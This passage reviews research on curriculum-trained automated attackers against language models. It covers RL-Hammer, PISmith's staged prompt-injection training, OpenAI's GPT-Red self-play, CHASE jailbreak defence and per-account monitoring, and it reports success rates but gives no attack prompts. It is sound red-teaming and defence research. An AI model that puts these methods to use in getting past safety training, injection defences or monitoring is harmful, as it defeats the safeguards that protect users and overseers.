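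$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the prompt works on both models,}\\ \alpha & \text{if it works only on the robust model,}\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it works only on the weak model,}\\ 0 & \text{if it works on neither,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Like Auto-RT, which gives partial credit for beating a weakened copy, this is a substitute reward and not a curriculum, since the objective never changes. In one test, rewards from the weak model rose first and those from the robust model followed, while direct training on the robust model earned almost nothing throughout.

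RL-Hammer did well against the models of its time. Its attacker trained on both Llama and GPT-4o succeeded on 98% of 100 test cases against GPT-4o, compared with 0% for one trained only on Llama. The table gives single-attempt success rates against four other models. Every attacker in the table except the first also trained on Llama.

| Attacker's training targets | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-4-Sonnet |
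|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 29% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

(The paper claims at least 80% on every target, but its own table gives 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude-4-Sonnet.)

The result for GPT-5 came from training on three models at once, with GPT-5-mini as a target of intermediate difficulty. The attacker trained on GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5 never succeeded against GPT-5, so training on the smaller model was not enough. Wen and colleagues don't report how an attacker trained only on GPT-5 and Llama performs against GPT-5, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini was necessary. The attacker that beat GPT-5 72% of the time beat GPT-5-mini only 29% of the time, another exception to the assumption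 that attacks that work on a harder target also work on easier ones.

Researchers still use RL-Hammer to test new defences, for example in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026). But adding an easy second target is not always the best remedy for sparse rewards. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained directly on the defended target and made better use of the attacker's few successes. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama with a defence against prompt injection, their method averaged 87% over 13 sets of tasks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for plain GRPO. They suggest that an undefended model and a strongly defended one may pull the attacker's training in different directions.

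### Choosing a model within reach

PISmith still needs some successes to learn from, and it found none against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra. In March 2026, the PISmith paper treated a target's difficulty as something researchers can't easily adjust during training. In September, *Climbing the Hill*, which shares three authors with that paper, adjusted the difficulty by changing the target model. Each stage runs PISmith against one model, starting with the attacker from the previous stage. The tasks and the training method stay the same.

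The attacker must already succeed against the next model some of the time, so that some groups of attempts are informative. Before each stage, Yin and colleagues stop updating the attacker and test it against the candidate models on the training tasks. If it can already beat the final target, they move straight to that model. Otherwise, they choose the most robust model that it beats at least once. If it beats none of them, the procedure stops. This check takes much less compute than training for a full stage before discovering that the attacker can't beat the model.

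They tested the method on *AgentDyn* (2026), a simulated environment in which agents have to revise their plans as they work. The planted instructions are in material that the agent must read to finish the user's task. The 560 test cases cover shopping, daily life and work on GitHub. The attacker was always Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The table shows success with one and ten attempts per case.

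| Final target | Training | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Direct (PISmith) | 0% | 0% |
| | RL-Hammer | 0% | 0% |
| | GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| | GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Direct (PISmith) | 0% | 0% |
| | RL-Hammer | 0% | 0% |
| | GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| | GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attackers trained on the GitHub cases, which make up 180 of the 560. On the other 380 cases, attackers trained on the best series for each target reached an ASR@10 of about 85% against Luna and 39% against Terra, so most of their success carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Training on Terra also improved the attacker's results against Luna, from 87.5% to 93.8%.

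The check before the Terra stage helps explain why the middle model, Luna, mattered. The attacker that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After also training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts (about 34) and in 6.1% of cases within ten attempts (11 cases). This attack was still very weak, but it succeeded often enough for further training to work.

Even with zero successes in 1,800 attempts, the true success rate could still have been as high as about one in 600, if the attempts were independent. By the end of training, the attacker that moved directly from GPT-5-nano to Terra succeeded on 1.2% of attempts at the GitHub cases, not far below the 1.9% at which the successful Terra stage began. But those successes came from only about four cases, compared with 11 for the successful stage, so the attacker had fewer kinds of task to learn from. It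 might still have improved with a much longer run.

### Why order is not enough

Every series in these tests, including the two that failed, went from weaker models to stronger ones. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-4o-mini lowered the ASR@10 against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, and omitting Luna lowered the ASR@10 against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. Ordering models by robustness is therefore not enough for a curriculum to work. After training on each model, the attacker must also be able to beat the next one at least occasionally.

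The harder model was the better one to train against first. In the earlier PISmith tests, single-attempt success on AgentDojo, another simulated environment, was 62% against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano. Ready-made attacks almost never worked on GPT-5-nano, but an attacker could still learn to beat it by training against it directly. If an attacker can learn to beat either model, the harder one can be a more useful first target because it rules out more of the attacks that would fail later.

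Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the prompts that successive attackers wrote for one test case. The attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt that openly contradicted the user's instructions, an approach that robust models learn to ignore. After training against GPT-5-nano, the attacker had already dropped this approach, and later stages refined its alternative instead of replacing it. Training against GPT-4o-mini had rewarded a kind of attack that would not work against Luna. Homotopy methods can fail in a similar way, when solving an easier problem leads the search to a poor solution of the harder one. One case can't show how common this pattern was, but it fits the results.

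The RL-Hammer experiments offer similar evidence. An attacker trained on GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in only 7% of cases against GPT-5-mini and 1% against GPT-5, compared with 56% against Gemini-2.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5 generation models seem to resist many attacks that worked on its older ones, so GPT-4o-mini may have been too old to serve as a first step.

Two models can resist the same share of attacks and still be vulnerable to different kinds, which a single ranking by robustness doesn't show. Scaled copies of one model are less likely to have this problem because each differs from the next only in how much of the weakening remains. Burzyński and colleagues found that the steps between copies can still be too large. With separate models, making a step smaller requires finding another model whose robustness falls between the two, and there may not be one.

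### Attacks on unfamiliar models

Training a new series for every target would take a lot of compute, so Yin and colleagues also tested the finished Terra attacker on six models it had never trained against.

| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
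| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |

The last of these is an open-weight model with a defence designed to resist attackers that adapt. Before any training, the attacker had succeeded on just one case against one of the six models, so its success must come from what it learned in the series. But the test doesn't show which stages were responsible, since Yin and colleagues tried only the final attacker on all six.

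Transfer varied widely by task. Against GLM-5.3-flash, ASR@10 was 43.9% on GitHub cases and 2.8% on shopping cases. The attacker had trained on the GitHub cases against other targets, so some of what it learned may apply mainly to GitHub tasks.

The attacker also succeeded on AgentDojo, which has 629 test cases in four settings, without training on it. Its ASR@10 against Terra was 29.9%, ranging from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on tasks in the messaging service Slack. The attacker whose training stopped at Luna reached 72.5% against Luna. Untrained attackers and a standard prewritten attack scored zero against these targets.

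The attacker did much worse against GPT-5.6-Sol, with an ASR@10 of 7.3%. OpenAI described Sol in 2026 as its most robust model yet to prompt injection. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol, but the attacker had passed their check, and its success rates against Sol were slightly higher than its rates against Terra at the start of the Terra stage. Further training might therefore work, though a similar starting rate doesn't guarantee a similar improvement.

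Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further on Muse-Spark-1.2, a model from Meta, and its ASR@10 against that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which it had not trained on, the rate rose from 22.0% to 73.9%, even though Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to prompt injection. An attacker trained on earlier models can therefore be a useful starting point for a new target, even one from a different developer. Yin and colleagues don't report training an attacker on Muse-Spark from scratch, so it is unknown how much the earlier training helped.

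### How far the comparison can be trusted

The cleanest comparison in the study is between starting with GPT-4o-mini and starting with GPT-5-nano, since both series had two stages and ended with the same target. Their results were very different. The benefit of adding Luna before Terra is less certain because the longer series also had an extra stage of training.

The same problem affects the comparison with direct training. Yin and colleagues don't report giving the direct attacker as many attempts as all the stages of a series combined. With the extra attempts, the direct attacker could have succeeded a few times by chance and started learning from those successes. Repeating direct training several times with the full number of attempts would show how often that happens.

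The published results give one figure for each series, with no range across training runs, but Burzyński and colleagues found that attackers with identical settings could differ widely. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 1.4% and 87.5%, but it might explain part of it. Yin and colleagues also used only one attacker model and compared only a few series. A larger attacker might find its own way to beat Luna, or might learn more from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers published the check before the Terra stage but not the one before Luna, so their explanation for GPT-4o-mini's failure rests mainly on the final results.

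All the models in the successful series came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. There is good evidence that some attacks depend on such similarities. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), universal GCG suffixes found on a small Qwen model succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model and 36.0% on a larger Qwen model, but only 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An RL-Hammer attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded in 99% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version and 11% against GPT-4o.

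Shared weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini is also an OpenAI model and was a poor first step. The Terra attacker's success against other developers' models also suggests that it learned something more general. But a series that starts with other developers' models and ends with an OpenAI model might work less well, and this study doesn't test that.

It also can't show whether the attacker has to train on the models one after another. RL-Hammer trained on the easy and hard models together and failed, but its easy model was Llama, not GPT-5-nano. A fairer test would be to train one attacker on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra at the same time, with the same total number of attempts as the series. RL-Hammer's earlier success with a mixture of Llama, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 suggests this could work.

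### What carries over to jailbreaking

A jailbreak attacker trained with GRPO should also need some success at the start of each stage. This need comes from how GRPO compares attempts, which is the same for jailbreaking and prompt injection. A jailbreak attacker may need less success, however, because a judge can often give partial marks to an incomplete answer.

The best series of models for jailbreaking could be different. Defences against prompt injection teach an agent to ignore instructions that don't come from the user, even if the action is harmless, while refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests from anyone. A model that resists one kind of attack may be an easy target for the other, so GPT-5-nano's usefulness against Luna is weak evidence that it would be a good first step towards a jailbreak. The prompts may not carry over either, since many injections work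 by confusing the agent about what the user wants, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

There is some direct evidence that training on more than one model can produce strong jailbreaks. In a test by Wen and colleagues, RL-Hammer succeeded on 99% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o and 97% of those to Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Jailbreak-R1, the attacker trained on weakened copies, succeeded on 10% and 1% with one attempt. Guo and colleagues had reported much higher rates for Jailbreak-R1 on a different set of requests, so the comparison probably depends heavily on the set-up. It is also a comparison of complete methods, so we can't tell from it how much the second model contributed.

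Similarity between models may be a better guide than robustness alone for choosing the models in a jailbreak series. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models, sampling ten answers to each. They measured similarity by checking whether two models represented the same prompts as close neighbours, using a set of 10,000 harmless prompts. A prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another well when the two models were very similar. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so low similarity didn't rule out transfer.

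Angell and colleagues then made open-weight models more similar to chosen targets by training them on the targets' answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks found on the retrained models transferred better to the targets. This kind of retraining might supply a missing intermediate model when no existing one is close enough to the target, but the experiment tested only direct transfer and did not continue training an attacker on the target.

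## What curriculum attacks mean for safety testing and defence

When an automated attack never succeeds in a developer's test, the model may be robust, or the attacker may have had too little feedback to learn from. In one set-up that Burzyński and colleagues tested, directly trained attackers failed in all 768 attempts at a chemical-weapon task. Attackers trained with a curriculum, using the same number of prompts, succeeded 34% of the time against the same model.

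### What a zero success rate shows

More test attempts would not have revealed the problem. After 768 failures in independent attempts, a tester could be fairly confident that the true success rate was below 0.4%. But that limit applies only to prompts from the attackers in the test, and the curriculum attackers succeeded at more than 80 times that rate.

Published defences have often looked strong because they were tested against weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* re-examined 12 defences, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. When attacks were adapted to each defence and given large computing budgets, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Spotlighting, for example, marks the text that a model should trust. A standard set of prompt injections succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while a tailored search succeeded more than 95% of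 the time. The study used familiar methods such as reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and a competition with more than 500 participants, so a curriculum is only one of several ways to strengthen a test.

A developer can learn more from a failed attack by running the same attacker against a weakened copy of the model. If the attacker fails there too, it is probably at fault. If it succeeds on the copy but never earned a reward while training against the original, the developer can conclude only that it can write attack prompts. It might still have been able to learn to beat the original. Test reports would therefore be more useful if they included the attacker's rewards during training as well as its final success rate.

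A curriculum can also fail by chance. Burzyński and colleagues tested eight combinations of task and set-up on Gemma, and in five of them at least one of the three curriculum attackers had a success rate that rounded to zero. A tester who trained only that attacker could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

### What developers and outsiders can test

A developer holds the weights, so it can make weakened copies, and the checkpoints from its own safety training may provide more intermediate targets with little extra work. Burzyński and colleagues suggest reusing one refusal-weakening adapter for other kinds of harmful request. They also suggest using the same method to look for other rare behaviour, such as promoting conspiracy theories unprompted. They haven't tested this idea, which would require versions of the model that show the behaviour to different degrees and a judge that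 can recognise it.

At the experiments' prices, training three attackers on each of 47 tasks would cost about $7,000, while training three on a mixture of tasks would cost about $600. Also running direct training and the propensity bound would roughly triple these costs but would cover cases where the curriculum did worse. Attacking larger models would cost more. The experiments covered only single messages sent to the model itself, so a developer would need separate tests for conversations, agents and external safeguards such as classifiers.

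Outsiders can't make weakened copies of a model whose weights are private. They have to start with milder requests or train against other models, as Yin and colleagues did, and may find no intermediate target close enough to the final one. An outside evaluator's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a developer's failure with a well-designed curriculum. A developer could strengthen outside testing by letting trusted evaluators query weakened copies on its own servers, but it would have to guard access closely because those copies answer harmful requests.

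### Self-play

A developer can also let the difficulty rise without designing a sequence. In self-play, an attacker and a defender train against each other, so each improvement in one gives the other a harder problem. If $\theta_t$ stands for the attacker after round $t$ and $\phi_t$ for the defender, a simple version alternates between two steps:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\text{Train}(\theta_t \text{ against } \phi_t),\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\text{Train}(\phi_t \text{ against } \theta_{t+1}).$$

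Both models keep what they have learned, so each round has a warm start. But self-play doesn't meet the strict definition of a curriculum attack, because nobody fixes the final target in advance. The difficulty also may not rise steadily, since a defender can forget how to resist an old attack while learning to resist a new one.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. According to Wallace and colleagues, each round begins with an ordinary task, such as a web search, and a place where an outsider could plant text. The attacker receives a goal and can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, which discourages it from avoiding attacks by doing nothing.

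During training, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist one kind of attack, and the attacker then switched to another. Simple attacks appeared early and more elaborate ones later. Wallace and colleagues call this a useful curriculum for both models. They also found that later versions of the attacker were better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker wasn't just adapting to its latest opponent.

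### What GPT-Red did for robustness

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one class of attack, the planted text imitates the target's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks it had held out of training, which included the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, whole datasets and all of agentic coding. The model resisted more than half the attacks in every held-out group and 89% in the best one. OpenAI reports that on its hardest test of direct injections, where the attacker writes in the chat, GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model four months earlier.

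GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, which helped train it, but other attackers may do better. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker partly on other GPT-5.6 models, but never on Sol, and it succeeded against Sol in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Yin and colleagues planted instructions in outside material and allowed more attempts. Still, a model's resistance to the attacker that helped train it is a poor guide to its resistance to others.

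The experiments don't isolate the effect of rising difficulty. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained by self-play with defenders trained against fixed attackers, which were ordinary models prompted to attack. Self-play produced the most robust defenders in the least time. But the self-play attackers had been trained to attack, so they may have produced more robust defenders simply because they were stronger.

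Another of their comparisons comes closer. Attackers trained against a fixed defender learned to beat it, but they did worse against others and tended to repeat the same strategies. This suggests that training against a changing defender teaches more general skills, but Wallace and colleagues give no figures for this result. Variety could also explain the difference, because a changing defender presents more kinds of weakness as well as greater difficulty. They saw a similar loss of variety in self-play with only one defender, and adding more defenders helped.

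A better test would save the defender at several points during self-play and train new attackers against those saved versions. One attacker would face them in their original order, another in random order, and a third would face only the last version. Each attacker would get the same number of attempts. More evidence would be needed for jailbreaks anyway, because GPT-Red has had less training on them than on prompt injection.

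### CHASE

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaking, using a single graphics card. The attacker learns to rewrite harmful requests without seeing examples of jailbreaks. Its reward multiplies a score for getting past the refusal by a score for keeping to the original request, so a prompt that gets a detailed answer to a different question gets a low reward. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B, then trains to refuse the rewrites that worked.

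The defender also had a shortage of feedback, because it refused almost every plain harmful request and complied with almost every successful rewrite. Most groups of answers were therefore all good or all bad, which gave GRPO little to compare. Reinforcement learning still raised the defender's refusal rate on the rewrites from zero to 48%. Markasserithodi and colleagues collected the best of these refusals, added synthetic refusals where there were none, and trained the model to imitate them alongside ordinary helpful answers.

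The defender was tested on five types of attack that it had not trained on. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of how convincing and specific an answer is.

| Cycles of attack and defence | Average harm score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | |
| 1 | 0.272 | 43.2% |
| 2 | 0.162 | 66.1% |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76.0% |

As the defender improved, the attacker got past its refusals more often, from 51% of cases in the first cycle to 76% in the third. But the answers it obtained became much less convincing, with the average rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Counting successes alone would have made the defence look as if it was getting worse.

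*CHASE* doesn't isolate the effect of rising difficulty either. Its main comparison replaced the attacker's rewrites with prompts from PAIR, an existing attack that repeatedly revises a prompt. The defender trained on those prompts became very good at resisting PAIR, but its average harm score fell by only 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for one cycle of *CHASE*. The source of the attacks mattered, but both defenders had gone through only one cycle. Later cycles introduced a harder opponent, new attacks and more training together. A control could give the defender the same amount of extra training on more rewrites from the first attacker.

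The defender became safer but less helpful. After one cycle, its score on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but complied with only 44.4% of 250 harmless prompts that look risky. It was most likely to refuse games and fiction, which many jailbreaks imitate. These problems could be worse after three cycles.

### An earlier attempt with image classifiers

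Researchers tried curricula for defence well before they used them to jailbreak language models. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The attack that produced these examples took $k$ steps to increase the classifier's error, and more steps made it stronger. Training began with unaltered pictures ($k=0$), and $k$ rose by one whenever accuracy had not improved for ten passes through the data.

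The curriculum did worse than ordinary adversarial training until Cai and colleagues added other techniques. The table shows results for one network on CIFAR-10. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack they tried.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks from the start | 45.39% |
| Curriculum only | 41.09% |
| Curriculum with rounding | 62.78% |
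| Mixed attack strengths with rounding | 39.90% |
| Curriculum with both | 65.93% |

Training on stronger attacks could make the classifier forget how to resist weaker ones. On another dataset, it learned to resist six-step attacks almost perfectly, but its accuracy against them fell below 10% after it trained on nine-step attacks. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed weaker attacks back into later stages. They also rounded pixel values when using the classifier, which left attackers fewer possible changes.

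On these figures, the curriculum added 26 percentage points to the other two techniques. But most of the method's advantage disappeared in a later test. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reproduces the results from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021, first released in 2019). Under a 20-step attack, accuracy was 46.06% with the method and 45.80% with standard adversarial training. On unaltered pictures, the method was about ten points less accurate than standard adversarial training. Rounding may have hidden useful gradients from the attacks in the original test without making the classifier much more robust, though the two tests also used different networks.

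Other ways of raising the difficulty helped a little more. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that well-optimised attacks matter most late in training and can do harm early on, and a schedule based on this reached 48.70%. The 2020 paper's method stops each attack soon after it fools the network, so attacks take more steps as the network improves, much as difficulty rises with skill in self-play. It reached 46.13% with the usual limit on changes to the picture and 49.86% when training allowed larger changes. For image classifiers, then, these curricula improved on standard training by at most about four points under this attack.

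### Training on the attacks found

Training on discovered attacks is the most direct defence, and GPT-Red and *CHASE* suggest that it can protect against some attacks the model hasn't seen. Training on a fixed collection of attacks is less reliable. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, including three that trained models on known attacks, and none proved robust to attackers who adapted. An attacker can also train further against the improved model, so the developer has to keep finding new attacks and training on them.

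Forgetting is a reason to keep old attacks in both the training data and the tests. In *CHASE*, for instance, translating requests into less common languages became slightly more effective on one of the two benchmarks after the first cycle. The average improvement across all attacks would have hidden this.

OpenAI used a great deal of computation for such training and reports no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6, whereas *CHASE* needed little computation but made its model noticeably less helpful. Both teams kept their attacker models private because a model trained to find weaknesses could also help outsiders. Burzyński and colleagues did not retrain their targets on the attacks they found, so it remains unclear whether attacks from a curriculum of weakened copies make better training material than other attacks.

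### Watching for patterns across requests

A provider can also try to detect the search for an attack. One single-task training run by Burzyński and colleagues used 25,600 prompts, and an attacker who sent even a fraction of these to a commercial model would leave a conspicuous record. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated curriculum attack got past two deployed safeguard classifiers. They recommended monitoring across many interactions.

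Counting flags per account could expose an attacker even if the classifier misses most of the attempts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 and catches only 10% of an attacker's attempts. After 1,000 requests each, an ordinary user will have one flag on average and the attacker will have 100. If the provider investigates accounts with at least ten flags, it will almost certainly find the attacker, while the chance of investigating the ordinary user is about one in nine million.

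With real users, false flags cluster among certain people, because a chemistry teacher or security researcher may ask many legitimate questions that look suspicious. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts. To detect this, the provider may have to link similar requests across accounts, which means storing and comparing more of its users' data.

The provider may not see most of the search. Training against weakened copies can run on the attacker's own hardware, and a series of commercial models may belong to several companies, each of which sees only part of the search. Once trained, the attacker may need very few attempts, even against a model it has never trained on. Monitoring is therefore likely to work best when the attacker must do much of the search on the protected system.

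OpenAI lists real-time monitoring among its safeguards, but its summary of GPT-Red gives no figures for what the monitoring costs or how many attacks it stops. A useful trial would measure how many attempts an attacker makes before detection, how often at least one of those attempts succeeds, and how many legitimate users the system wrongly investigates.
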